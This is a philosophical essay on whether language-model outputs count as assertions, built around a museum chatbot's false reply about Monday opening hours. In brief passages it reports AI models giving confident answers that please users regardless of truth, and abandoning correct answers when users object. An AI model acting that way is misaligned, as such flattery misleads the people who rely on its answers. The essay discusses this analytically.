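# Whether Language Model Outputs Count as Assertions

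## What an assertion is, and how a chatbot comes to produce a statement

Assertion is the speech act of claiming that something is the case. A speech act is something people do by speaking or writing, such as promising, asking or warning. Teaching, testimony and most everyday exchange of information depend on assertion. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce enormous numbers of sentences that look like assertions. Philosophers disagree about whether any of them are assertions and, if so, who is making them. Some hold that the chatbot itself makes the claim. Others attribute the claim to the company or organisation behind the chatbot, and still others think that nobody has claimed anything, even if the reader has learned something. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) named the view that chatbots make assertions the Thesis of Chatbot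 Assertion. They found that few theorists had endorsed it, but that it is harder to dismiss than it looks.

### The museum's Monday reply

Suppose a visitor types "Are you open on Mondays?" into the chat window on a museum's website. The window shows "Yes, the museum is open on Mondays." This is false, and the visitor arrives on a Monday to find the museum closed.

The visitor is the user of the chatbot. The museum, which offers the chatbot to the public, is the deployer. The AI company that trained the underlying language model is the developer, and quite possibly nobody there has ever thought about this museum's opening days. The text in the window is the output, whether or not it counts as an assertion.

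London Museum made this arrangement in July 2025, when it launched Clio 1.0, a chat tool that answers questions about its collections. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 writes the answers, so the museum is the deployer and Anthropic is the developer. In *Introducing our conversational search agent*, Thomas (2025), the museum's head of digital innovation, told visitors that the tool's reliance on the museum's own data keeps its answers credible. But Thomas added that an answer to "what's the best object in the collection?" need not represent the museum's views, and directed anyone who wants the museum's position on an issue to the ordinary site search, because the chat tool paraphrases. So a deployer may vouch for its chatbot's output on some subjects and disclaim it on others. A sentence about opening days doesn't clearly fit either group.

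Sometimes the developer and the deployer are the same company, as with OpenAI, which trains the models behind ChatGPT and offers ChatGPT to the public. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1635* (2026), a couple planning a sunset hike on Mount Misen in Japan reportedly got 5:30 PM from ChatGPT as the time of the last ropeway, and reached the summit to find the service already closed. The mistake is much like the museum's, but the ropeway's operator had no part in the exchange, so if anyone asserted the wrong time, it was not the operator.

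### Content and force

A guard at a museum entrance who tells a passer-by "The museum is open on Mondays" asserts that it is. If the passer-by repeats the words with a rising tone, they are asking whether that is true. A journalist who reports that an old brochure contains the same sentence is quoting it without vouching for it. When an actor playing a guard says the line on stage, the audience doesn't take the actor to be telling them when a museum is open.

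The sentence's content is always the proposition that the museum is open on Mondays, which is true or false whoever utters it. Speakers can do different things with that content, and philosophers call what a speaker does with it the force of the utterance. The logician Gottlob Frege used the term assertoric force for what makes an utterance a claim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* explains, Frege saw that this force can be absent from part of a sincere remark. Someone who says "If the museum is open on Mondays, we can go after lunch" asserts the whole conditional without asserting that the museum is open on Mondays.

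Saying something true is not enough to make an assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* describes a person in a windowless room who says "It's raining" to test a microphone. If it happens to be raining outside, the person has said something true without asserting anything.

The Monday reply is therefore harder to classify than it seems to the visitor. It is a declarative sentence, it answers the question, and it contains no "perhaps". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on assertion counts such features as surface properties, by which a competent speaker recognises an assertion, and distinguishes them from the deep properties that make something an assertion. The dispute is about whether the reply also has the deep properties.

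The way people talk about chatbots is some evidence that their outputs differ in force. Williams and Bayne point out that chatbots appear to switch between modes, producing questions, recommendations, quotations and pretence as well as apparent statements of fact. Researchers who worry about "hallucination", meaning falsehoods presented as facts, assume that only some outputs present things as facts. Nobody makes the same complaint about a short story that a user has requested. This shows that people sort outputs by force fairly consistently. It is weaker evidence that the outputs themselves have force, since an audience can also sort an actor's lines into the character's questions and claims.

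The philosopher J. L. Austin, who founded the general theory of speech acts, distinguished three acts in any utterance: the locutionary act of uttering meaningful words, the illocutionary act performed in uttering them (such as asserting, asking, or warning), and the perlocutionary act of affecting the hearer, such as by convincing or frightening them. *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies this scheme to a model that produces "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to any calendar. It treats the words as the locutionary act, an assertion claiming knowledge as the illocutionary act, and getting the user to rely on the claim as the perlocutionary act. In the museum example, the words are on the screen and the visitor did make a wasted journey, but the illocutionary act remains in dispute. The journey cannot settle it, because somebody who overheard the actor through an open door might also have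 set off for the museum.

Language models are fairly good at distinguishing force from content when someone else is speaking. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with Moore's paradox, in which a sentence such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true yet sounds absurd as an assertion. They asked 12 models whether a speaker named Robin makes sense in saying "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." In one condition, Robin sincerely stated the whole sentence. In another, a teacher had asked pupils to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment, and Robin's line was "The side gate is closed." The reading scenario raised acceptance of such sentences by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering, and by 40 when they did not. For an ordinary coherent sentence, the same change in scenario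 shifted acceptance by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

That result concerns how models judge Robin's speech. They can evidently distinguish asserting from reading aloud, but this does not show which of the two they are doing themselves, or that their own outputs carry force. Zheng and colleagues also asked the models which sentences a speaker could say in various states of evidence and belief, and found that the models' judgements as listeners did not match their answers about speakers. The models' written reasoning suggested that they were recalling a known rule about the paradox.

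### Four families of theory

Theories of what gives an utterance assertoric force fall mostly into four families.

*Norms.* Timothy Williamson, who began the current debate, proposed that assertion is the speech act subject to one rule of the form "one must: assert *p* only if *p* has property C". For Williamson, C is the property of being known by the speaker, while rivals say that *p* must be true, or that the speaker must believe it or have justification for it. The rule applies to an assertion even when the speaker breaks it, so the Monday reply can be an assertion even though it is false.

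On the commitment account, to assert something is to take on a responsibility. Charles Sanders Peirce understood this chiefly as a liability to penalties if the claim turns out false. Robert Brandom understands it as a duty to defend the claim against legitimate challenges, which on most versions the speaker can escape only by withdrawing the claim. If the Monday reply is an assertion in this sense, then somebody or something owes the visitor a defence or a retraction.

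Robert Stalnaker describes the common ground of a conversation as the propositions that the parties take for granted together, and treats an assertion as a proposal to add one more. If the visitor accepts the reply and asks "Which galleries are open that day?", the Monday opening has become part of the common ground. Suppositions and conjectures can enter it in the same way, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry denies that Stalnaker's model by itself captures what is special about assertion.

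On accounts based on belief and intention, an assertion is the outward expression of a state of mind. In a definition adapted from Paul Grice, a speaker asserts *p* by intending the hearer to believe *p*, to recognise that intention, and to have this recognition as part of their reason for believing *p*. Because liars make assertions, most versions do not require the speaker to believe *p*, only to express that belief or mean to be taken as having it.

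Belief-and-intention accounts seem the hardest for chatbots to satisfy, because they require attitudes that a language model may not have. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) describes how an enthusiast might concede that the output is not assertion, call it "quasi-assertion", and argue that the attitudes behind an assertion may make no difference to how a hearer gets knowledge from it. This reply is somewhat plausible in the museum case, because if the chatbot had given the right day, the visitor would have been as well served by it as by the guard.

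The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2017) adds two views to the four families. The grammatical view identifies assertions by the declarative sentences used to make them. The "no-assertion" view holds that the word does not pick out any single interesting kind of act. In its simplest form, the grammatical view would count the Monday reply as an assertion, but its defenders would then have to explain away the microphone test.

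Another question is whether theories built for human speakers should decide the matter. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) predict that anyone who applies these theories to machines will find them too human-centred, and will then abstract from the human details until some notion of assertion fits. They leave that work to others, and Cappelen is sceptical of the category of assertion itself. Williams and Bayne doubt that such a revision will succeed, because a revised theory would have to be better than the existing ones for reasons other than the wish to count machines as asserting.

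### How the reply comes about

Several of these arguments depend on how a chatbot produces its words. The process begins with *pretraining*, long before the visitor arrives. The developer uses a training program to feed stretches of text from a vast collection to a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. The network assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. The program then adjusts the values so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. After many repetitions, the network is very good at estimating how a text will continue.

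Given the museum visitor's question, a model that has only been pretrained might continue with an answer or with five more questions like those on a help page, since text can continue in both ways. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that anything capable of assertion must produce outputs with descriptive functions, and that such a model does not. As Williams and Bayne report the reasoning, the function of the model's sentences may be merely to be statistically probable. A probable sentence about opening days will often be true, but only as a by-product of being probable.

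The developer then *fine-tunes* the model, training it further towards the behaviour the developer wants. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare answers, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the ratings reward correctness, or fidelity to documents supplied to the model ("groundedness"), then the model's sentences arguably now have the function of being true, somewhat as hearts have the function of pumping blood. Butlin and Viebahn allow that models fine-tuned in this way may meet their requirement of descriptive function. A model can meet it and still give false replies, just as a heart can fail to pump. But they deny that these models make assertions, because they also require that the people a speaker deals with can sanction it, meaning penalise it for a bad assertion, for example through lost credibility.

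How much fine-tuning achieves here depends on what the ratings rewarded. *The Polite Liar* gives a bleaker account, in which training on human feedback favours answers that satisfy users, whether or not they are true. A confident "Yes", for example, pleases a visitor who hopes to come on Monday. The two descriptions could both be right about different models, or about different parts of one model's training, and reflecting on the concept of assertion cannot show which one applies.

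The *deployer's instructions* come next. The museum adds text to the model's input rather than retraining the model. *London Museum's Conversational Search* (Thomas) gives ordinary examples for Clio, such as "Use British spelling" and "Don't link to external websites". The museum's products team writes these instructions because it knows the museum's sensitivities well. A separate, smaller model has converted the museum's records into lists of numbers, which the system uses to find passages similar in meaning to a visitor's question. The system then gives Claude those passages along with the question. Before Claude computes anything, its input therefore contains the museum's instructions, some of the museum's records and the visitor's words.

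The false reply about Monday could have come about in at least two ways. The museum may have left an old page of opening hours among its records, in which case the model repeated a mistake that a staff member once wrote. Or the records may contain nothing about Mondays, and the model filled the gap with what is usual for museums in its training text. In that case, no person ever wrote that this museum was open on Mondays. The visitor cannot tell which happened. A theory that traces the claim back to the museum can explain the first case much more easily than the second.

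The last step is *sampling*, in which the system uses the model's probabilities to choose words, usually by drawing each token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The system raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives the opening token "Yes" a probability of 0.6, "No" 0.3 and "The" 0.1. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities are unchanged. At 0.5, "Yes" rises to about 0.78 and "No" falls to about 0.20. At 2, "Yes" falls to about 0.47 and "No" rises to about 0.33. The system adds the drawn token to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next one, so after "Yes," the words "the museum is open on Mondays" are very likely to follow.

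A single random draw may therefore have decided what the visitor read, and another visitor with the same question could have got "No, the museum is closed on Mondays." Thomas warns users that Clio's answers to a repeated question vary, and attributes this to the earlier turns of the conversation, which become part of the input. Sampling can make the answers vary even when the input is identical.

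No deployer can expect careful set-up to remove every error. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites studies in which even the best tools sometimes give false information, at rates that vary a good deal by topic. The museum can thus know in advance that some of its chatbot's replies will be false, without knowing which. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to say that the museum speaks through its chatbot, because it is unclear whether the museum can still mean to stand behind every reply.

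### Who asserted it?

No person chose the sentence, or read it before the visitor did. That is the main reason why the candidates multiply.

A *proxy assertion* is one that a party, the principal, makes through another, as an organisation does through a spokesperson. If the chatbot is a proxy, the museum is the natural principal because it put the chatbot on the website to answer visitors, though the AI company is another candidate. Users can be principals too. A visitor who has the chatbot draft a message to a friend, and then sends it, has made the claims in the message.

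Those who deny that chatbot outputs are full assertions disagree about how close they come. Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots make *proto-assertions*, which have some features of assertion, or have all of them in part. Their model is the toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless, but that users make believe that the chatbot is a speaker and can learn about the world by doing so. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions that language models cannot plausibly have. If that is right, the Monday reply has no content to assert, so the question of its force does not arise.

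| Position | Who asserted that the museum is open on Mondays? | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots assert | The chatbot | Defined by Williams and Bayne; Cappelen and Dever expect a theory that allows it |
| Proxy assertion | The museum, through the chatbot; on some versions the AI company | Discussed and rejected as a general account by Williams and Bayne |
| Assertion requires sanctions | Not the chatbot; people can still use AI systems to make proxy assertions | Butlin and Viebahn |
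| Proto-assertion | Nobody in the full sense; the chatbot proto-asserted it | Williams and Bayne |
| Fictionalism | Nobody; in the make-believe, the chatbot did | Mallory |
| Outputs lack meaning | Nobody; the output has no literal meaning | Hattiangadi and Schoubye |

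## Signs, instruments and recorded messages before chatbots

Museums gave out their opening days on painted boards and recorded telephone messages long before they had chatbots. Philosophers and linguists have argued about these objects too, because they deliver a sentence to someone when nobody nearby is speaking. Comparing the Monday reply with these older cases shows that some of its features are less new than they look. The cases can be roughly ordered by how much of the message a person composed.

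### From the painted sign to the phone assistant

A person composed every word of a museum's painted board that reads "Closed on Mondays", but that person need not be the one who asserts it. Briciu, in *Indexicals and Communicative Affordances*, distinguishes a token, which is a physical set of words, from an utterance, which is an act somebody performs with them. A worker who makes a STOP sign produces a token but doesn't tell anyone to stop. A traffic officer who uses the sign to direct drivers does tell them to stop, and a second officer can do so again with the same sign. By the same reasoning, the museum, not the signwriter, asserts that it is closed on Mondays, and it does so by hanging the board. Briciu would date the assertion to the moment of reading, so that the museum makes a new one for every visitor. It seems at least as natural to say that the museum makes one assertion, which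 lasts as long as the board hangs there.

"Please mind the gap" is a request, so a station that plays a recording of it asserts nothing, or at most implies that there is a gap. Briciu gives an example closer to the museum's. A station master who works alone records "The fast train now approaching platform one does not stop here" and sets the loudspeakers to play it according to the timetable, without learning the timetable. One day it plays while the station master is away and asleep. Briciu concludes that the station master informed the passengers about the train when they heard the announcement, despite having no belief about that train at the time.

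The idea of speaking at a distance goes back to *The Answering Machine Paradox* (Sidelle 1991), which discusses greetings such as "I'm not here now". Sidelle thinks that recording a greeting is a way of arranging to make an utterance later, just as someone who plants a bomb on a plane destroys the plane when the bomb goes off, perhaps thousands of miles away. Briciu defends this against an objection from Roy Sorensen about a video will in which the speaker announces "I am dead". If asserters must present themselves as believing the claim at the time, nobody can assert that, because the dead have no beliefs. Briciu answers that a station master who is asleep when his train announcement plays is in much the same position, and nobody finds the announcement paradoxical. To assert something through a device, the speaker must set it up to produce a particular sentence at an intended time and place,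 the device must do so, and the speaker must have the authority to make the claim. If a glitch plays the message at some other time, the speaker has not made an utterance.

A telephone *talking clock* joins recorded phrases and numbers mechanically, so no person ever composed the whole sentence that a caller hears at 3:42. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, discusses a similar case, a drive-through sign that reads "You are our (nth) drive-thru customer" and takes the number from a counter. The message changes with each car, but Nickel denies that the sign is its author, partly because a designer who knows the input can predict exactly what will appear. If the clock isn't an author either, the obvious candidate for asserting the time, at the moment the caller hears it, is the telephone company, because it, like the station master, has arranged for the right sentence to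 come out at the right moment.

A car park display that reads "86 lots available" gets its number from sensors. Wee (2025), in *Automation in Communication*, gives two reasons for not treating the programmer as the speaker. Computers can already write programs, so there may be no human programmer, and any human programmer doesn't know how many spaces are free at a given moment. The second reason is weaker than it seems, because the station master didn't know what the loudspeakers were announcing either. The programmer is an odd candidate anyway, for the same reason as the signwriter. The operator who put the display there to direct drivers has a much better claim to be asserting something when a driver reads it. But the operator chose only a sentence with a blank in it and a way of filling the blank.

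People wrote only the scale on a mercury thermometer. The manufacturer may vouch that the instrument is generally reliable, but hardly that a particular child has a temperature of 38.2°C. Nobody asserts that until the child's parent reads the thermometer and tells a doctor.

A *phone assistant* that reads out a looked-up fact doesn't fit neatly at the end of the order, because a person may have written every word. If the sentence comes from an encyclopedia, its writer asserted it, perhaps years ago, but not to this user or in answer to this question. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, contrasts two cases on either side of this one. When a phone reads out a text message from the user's brother, the brother makes the claim and the phone passes it on. But when a virtual assistant called Helen looked up the number of Covid-19 vaccine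 doses given worldwide (2,414,347,324 on 21 June 2021), no person had thought of that content or decided that anyone should receive it. If anybody asserts the figure, it is most plausibly the organisation running the assistant, at the moment of the answer, and it may vouch only for having copied the source correctly.

### Believing a speaker and relying on an instrument

The epistemology of testimony studies how people come to know things from what others tell them. Its standard view separates believing a speaker from relying on an instrument, even when both lead to the same belief. Freiman and Miller (2020) illustrate this distinction in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*. When Sam asks Penny whether the clinic is open and she says that it is, she gives a personal assurance and is responsible for the claim. When Sam takes his daughter's temperature, he alone is responsible for believing the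 reading.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has done most to defend this contrast. His *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief* (2012) holds that the process by which a hearer forms a belief extends into the speaker, so anyone assessing the belief must assess both people. The process does not extend into a clock in this way. His later *Epistemically engineered environments* (2020) keeps the contrast but adds that users are entitled to expect things of the people who design, make and maintain instruments. If a clock has stopped and the person responsible for checking it has neglected to do so, a passer-by who reads the wrong time may have an unjustified belief because of that neglect, even though nobody has made a false assertion.

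Ernest Sosa, by contrast, treats a speaker as one more instrument, since both give knowledge by reliably tracking the truth. Freiman and Miller reply that people say many false things, so testimony isn't generally reliable. This reply is rather hasty, because Sosa could answer that hearers rely on particular speakers about particular topics. Freiman and Miller make a better point about instruments, which is that people produce and maintain their reliability. Early thermometers filled with different liquids gave the same readings at 0 and 100 degrees but different readings in the same lukewarm bath, until scientists adjusted them against one another.

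In *Can Conversational AIs Testify?*, Faria (2024) writes that the orthodox view requires a testifier to believe the claim, to intend to deliver it and to be responsible, and so classes chatbots with thermometers. But human testifiers sometimes fail to meet these requirements too. Freiman and Miller cite Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist teacher who teaches evolution without believing it. They also describe a constable who sends a paperboy to find out how his wife is. The answer, "She's fine", comes back through a neighbour and a woman hanging out laundry, and the paperboy, if challenged, can fairly reply that he is only passing on what he heard. The phone assistant has much in common with the paperboy. A defender of the orthodox view could still insist that the teacher and the paperboy are people who have beliefs and responsibilities on other occasions.

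### Quasi-testimony

Freiman and Miller wanted a category between the two. They started from Bernard Williams's argument that a machine whose inner state leads directly to its printout can break down but cannot be insincere, and therefore asserts only in an impoverished sense. Nickel replies that designers can build insincerity in. If a coffee company pays engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops, the directions are insincere by design. Freiman and Miller add an example they heard from an engineer. When a call centre's automatic message puts a caller third in line, the designers may have chosen that number simply because they expect it to keep the caller waiting.

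They nevertheless think it too strict to require a capacity for insincerity, because that would exclude automated airport announcements. If an employee makes an assertion over a loudspeaker, it seems arbitrary to deny that the same words are an assertion when a computer produces them.

Their own definition of *quasi-testimony* (or quasi-assertion) has two conditions. First, people must have designed the machine's linguistic output so that receiving it feels sufficiently like receiving testimony. Second, the output must conform to an epistemic norm that is parasitic on, or similar enough to, the norm for human testimony in that context. The date stamp on a photograph qualifies because people treat it like a person's testimony about when the photograph was taken. An ECG trace doesn't qualify because it isn't linguistic.

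Freiman and Miller presumably use "conform" to mean that the designers produce the output under a norm, not that the output must satisfy it. If it had to satisfy the norm, a false announcement could never be quasi-testimony, yet they allow that a date stamp can be wrong. On this reading, the Monday reply qualifies if someone designed the chatbot to give correct answers.

They kept the prefix "quasi" because they saw four differences between human and machine assertion, and these have aged unevenly.

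A flight attendant can joke that anyone caught smoking in the lavatory will have to leave the aircraft immediately. Chatbots now routinely make and understand such jokes, which Freiman and Miller thought machines could not do.

Their main example was Google Duplex, a 2018 system that telephoned restaurants to book tables and probably couldn't have coped if anyone had changed the subject. A 2026 chatbot has no script and can answer a question about opening hours and then write a poem about the collection. The museum may instruct it to stay on the subject, but that only restricts a general ability that Duplex lacked.

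A payment system once charged a driver $81 billion for a tank of petrol, a mistake no human cashier would have made. Chatbots also err differently from people, but not in quite the same way. A chatbot can handle misspelled questions and would probably query the bill. Its typical mistake is plausible, like the Monday reply, and so is harder to notice. Because its answers are sampled, it can also give two visitors opposite answers to the same question, which would be very odd for a guard to do.

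For Freiman and Miller, testimony comes from a human being with moral worth and quasi-testimony does not, however fluent it is. They would reconsider if machines became conscious, but that is a separate dispute.

The paper predicted that all four differences would last as long as the machines were digital and ran code. Chatbots fit that description, so the prediction was wrong about play and context. The paper did acknowledge that it might be proved wrong, as Descartes had been, who found it inconceivable that a machine could reply meaningfully to whatever people said to it.

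Freiman has since moved on from quasi-testimony. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman 2023) rejected both "testimony-based" and "instrument-based" as descriptions of the beliefs people acquire from talking machines, and proposed "technology-based" instead. Freiman's 2024 paper introduced "AI-testimony", which requires that the output express a proposition, that an AI generate it and an algorithm deliver it with no human directly involved, and that receiving it feel like receiving human testimony. On this account, questions about intention, trust or responsibility are directed to the people and institutions behind the machine. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 thesis, argues that this revises the concept of testimony rather than merely modelling AI systems as testifiers.

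Freiman's category of "AI-testimony" excludes recordings, such as a defibrillator's spoken instructions, which seems right because somebody wrote those sentences in advance. But Freiman appears to count announcements that an algorithm assembles from a template and a few numbers. If so, the boundary would fall somewhere near the talking clock, and the category would include many announcements that nobody finds puzzling.

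### Two easy verdicts

A painted sign's assertion is better attributed to the person who puts it up than to the person who wrote it. This rule still requires someone to have chosen the sentence. Briciu's conditions require the speaker to set up a device to produce a particular sentence. A museum chatbot's reply, "Yes, the museum is open on Mondays," doesn't meet this requirement because nobody at the museum chose that sentence.

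Perhaps the condition could be looser, so that the museum only has to intend that the chatbot answer visitors' questions correctly. But the museum didn't set the chatbot up to give the false reply, so by Briciu's reasoning about glitches, the museum never uttered it. The museum would then have asserted all of the chatbot's true answers and none of its false ones, which can't be right, since the false ones are what visitors complain about. Or perhaps the museum intends to assert whatever the chatbot outputs. But it would then have asserted all of the chatbot's nonsense too, and no sensible museum intends that. A car park operator has a milder version of this problem when a sensor sticks at 86, because the operator chose the form of the sentence and could have listed every number that might appear in it.

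The rival rule, "instruments only indicate", works best when the reading is not a sentence. Nickel imagines a thermometer that spells out "The temperature of the item measured is 37 degrees." The mechanism is unchanged, and Nickel still denies that the thermometer is an author, because it draws no inferences and combines no information. Freiman and Miller, by contrast, allow that a measurement may be quasi-testimony if the user can read off the result without interpreting it. The wordy thermometer might also fit what Green and Michel (2022) call "verbal signaling" in *What Might Machines Mean?*. They consider this a relatively uncontroversial way for machines to communicate, and distinguish it from full speech acts, which they think machines can perform under certain conditions.

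Nickel seems right about the thermometer, because its sentences only label positions on a scale that the manufacturer fixed beforehand. A chatbot's sentences don't label positions on such a scale. Wee observes that a driver who sees free spaces behind a "Carpark full" sign will probably conclude that the machine is faulty, but a chatbot can produce a false sentence while working exactly as it does when it produces a true one.

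Computer-generated route directions already fell outside both rules in 2013. In Nickel's example, step 110 of the directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk takes the driver through a roundabout on the way to Volgograd Street. Possibly no one had ever considered that content, and no engineer could have predicted it the way a thermometer's designer can predict a reading. Nickel treats the system as the author of the content, but attributes the force to the person or company responsible for the system, or else to nobody.

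### What carries over to generated text

The museum may have asserted the Monday reply even though no one there knew about it, just as the station master made an assertion while asleep and without ever having learned the timetable. Goldberg's point about maintenance also applies to the museum. If it left an old page of opening hours among its records, the visitor is in much the same position as someone who reads a clock that nobody checked.

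A thermometer's reading also changes with the temperature, a feature that chatbots share only in part. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) found that what language models state about their own minds varies with how the question is framed and shows no dependence on the states it purports to report, which makes a chatbot a worse indicator than a thermometer on that subject. A chatbot should do better on the museum's opening days if it retrieves the museum's current records, because a change in the records can then change the answer.

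A language model's output has a weaker link to an original speaker than any of the relayed messages. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model trained on text inherits the products of testimony without the standing of a testifier, because no speaker in the exchange takes responsibility. It also predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of what people write more consistently than the identity of the sources. Someone who doubts the phone assistant can look up the encyclopedia article, and a visitor who doubts the Monday reply can check the old page if the reply came from there. If the model filled a gap with what is usual for museums, there is no page to check. The closest older case is then the route to Irkutsk, though the system computed that route from a map of actual roads.

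## The view that chatbots make assertions of their own

If no person chose the words "Yes, the museum is open on Mondays", perhaps the chatbot itself made the claim. Williams and Bayne's Thesis of Chatbot Assertion holds that chatbots that run on language models are the kind of thing that can assert, and that at least some of what current ones produce is assertion. The thesis could be true even if most outputs are something else and chatbots cannot promise or apologise. It does not cover every program that converses. Williams and Bayne see no serious reason to think that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could assert anything.

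Williams and Bayne give three reasons for taking seriously the thesis that chatbots make assertions of their own. Fine-tuned models have the function of informing people, chatbots shift between stating, asking, quoting and pretending, and they defend, explain and withdraw what they have stated. Williams and Bayne don't regard these reasons as proof.

### The function of informing

Butlin and Viebahn use "descriptive function" to mean, roughly, the function of producing true or informative sentences. The idea of a function that nobody has to intend comes from biology. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) quote a definition by the philosopher Karen Neander, on which an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of that type did that led natural selection to favour them. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because it explains why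 animals still have hearts and the noise doesn't.

Training selects too, so the function of a network's sentences depends on what the training rewards.

Pretraining rewards a model for matching existing text. Suppose that text includes an old brochure that reads "The museum is open on Mondays" and a novel in which a detective finds the museum open on a Monday. Both make the model more likely to produce the brochure's sentence, and would do so even if the museum had never opened on a Monday. Truth affects pretraining only through its influence on what people wrote, so a purely pretrained model's sentences seem to lack a descriptive function.

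If the developer then fine-tunes the model for correctness, the model answers as it does partly because earlier answers of this kind were true. If the facts had been different, the raters would have rated those answers differently. This holds even if the raters never saw a question about this museum, because the training selects a general way of answering, which produced the Monday reply.

The argument is weaker for models tuned for groundedness. If the museum's records include an out-of-date page, a model that repeats the page does what this training selects for. Its sentence arguably serves to report the page's contents, and describes the museum accurately only if the page does.

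Cappelen and Dever think that pretraining alone can make a model aim at truth. They argue that most people who wrote the training text were trying to write something true, so the text is largely true, and so is the model's output. They compare this to a child who picks up truthful habits of speech from the people around it. But adults correct a child who repeats a falsehood, whereas pretraining rewards copying a falsehood as much as copying a truth. Butlin and Viebahn's position therefore seems stronger.

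A shorter argument appeals to the designers' intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* holds that language models have the function their programmers intended, which is to produce true sentences relevant to people's queries. Cappelen and Dever resist this because designers have little control over the network's final values and can hardly interpret them. That standard seems too strict, since farmers who knew no genetics bred dogs to herd sheep, and herding is still the function of those dogs.

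Whichever route one takes, the ratings may not have rewarded truth. Cappelen and Dever quote the philosopher Emma Borg, who writes that the norm of language model outputs "is plausibility not truth" and concludes that they are meaningful but not assertions. Cappelen and Dever reply that people talk plenty of nonsense too, yet most theorists still think that people aim at truth. This doesn't quite address Borg's point, which is about the standard that applies to the outputs and not just how often they fall short of it. A better reply is that the standard depends on the training, and some training does reward truth.

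Even if the Monday reply clearly had the function of describing something, that would not be enough to make it an assertion. A thermometer also has the function of informing people, and almost nobody thinks that thermometers assert anything. A descriptive function would still fit several well-known accounts of assertion, including Michael Dummett's view that assertions aim at truth.

### Changes of mode

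People sort chatbot outputs into claims, questions and stories, but this is limited evidence that chatbots make assertions of their own, because an audience can sort an actor's lines in the same way. It is better evidence if the chatbot's later outputs depend on the distinction. Suppose a visitor asks a museum's chatbot for a short story in which a girl spends a Monday at the museum, and then asks, "So are you open on Mondays?" A good chatbot won't cite the story as evidence that the museum is open. If it answers that the museum is closed on Mondays, it won't apologise for the story either. It treats the same sentence differently depending on whether it appeared in a story or an answer.

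Zheng and colleagues describe such differences in terms of norms. Someone who is reading aloud, quoting, reciting or acting a part can say something false without breaking any rule. Guessing and promising do commit the speaker, but not in the way assertion does. On this view, a real change of mode is a change in the rule that governs the sentence, so the argument from modes works only if such rules can apply to a chatbot. Zheng and colleagues also put teasing, misspeaking and reading aloud in one loosely defined group, so their tests don't show how finely models distinguish among the things a speaker can do other than assert.

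Someone who holds that users merely pretend the chatbot is a speaker can accept all of this. In an improvised play, an actor might play a novelist who tells a story and then answers a neighbour's questions. The novelist's story would still be distinct from the novelist's answers, even though the actor would have asserted neither.

### Defending, explaining and withdrawing

When adults assert something, others expect them to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain why they think it is true, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and withdraw it if it turns out to be unsupported. Williams and Bayne find that advanced chatbots meet all these expectations to an impressive degree, though far from perfectly. If the visitor types "Your leaflet says Tuesday to Sunday", the museum's chatbot may well reply that the leaflet is right and its earlier answer was wrong, which a talking clock can't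 do.

Chatbots can also recover from misunderstandings. In an example from Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?*, a user asks what Paris is known for, gets an answer about the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower, and explains that they meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and describes the Texan town, including its replica Eiffel Tower with a cowboy hat.

This is probably the best of the three reasons, because it separates chatbots most clearly from the older devices. It also bears directly on the commitment account, which holds that someone who asserts a claim must defend it or withdraw it. Williams and Bayne say that the behaviour makes a much stronger initial case for chatbots than for thermometers, clocks and recorded messages, but they do not conclude from it alone that chatbots are asserters.

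A withdrawal supports the thesis only if the chatbot makes it for a good reason. Chatbots sometimes give up a correct answer just because the user objects, which looks more like politeness than retraction. Withdrawals also usually come with an apology. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that even a chatbot with the beliefs needed for assertion might lack the social standing and the beliefs about itself that an apology requires, since echoing other people's first-person language doesn't give it first-person beliefs. Retraction requires less than apology, but it also involves the first person, because people can withdraw only their own claims. A chatbot can keep track of which sentences it has produced, since the conversation so far is part of its input, but it is less clear that this makes them its own claims.

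### Whether the theories are too human

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever complain with good reason that theories of assertion are too human-centred. Philosophers built these theories when humans were the only speakers they could study, so some of their conditions for assertion may reflect how people happen to communicate rather than what assertion is.

But Cappelen and Dever do not supply the more abstract theory. Williams and Bayne's demand that it be better on independent grounds is fair, because a notion of assertion can be made abstract enough to fit even a doorbell.

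Some of the necessary work may already exist. In 1971 the philosopher David Armstrong proposed replacing the intentions in Grice's theory with objectives, because a speaker can have an objective with little confidence of achieving it, as when someone lost in the hills shouts for help. Green and Michel adopt this proposal and add that an objective, unlike some kinds of intention, does not seem to require consciousness.

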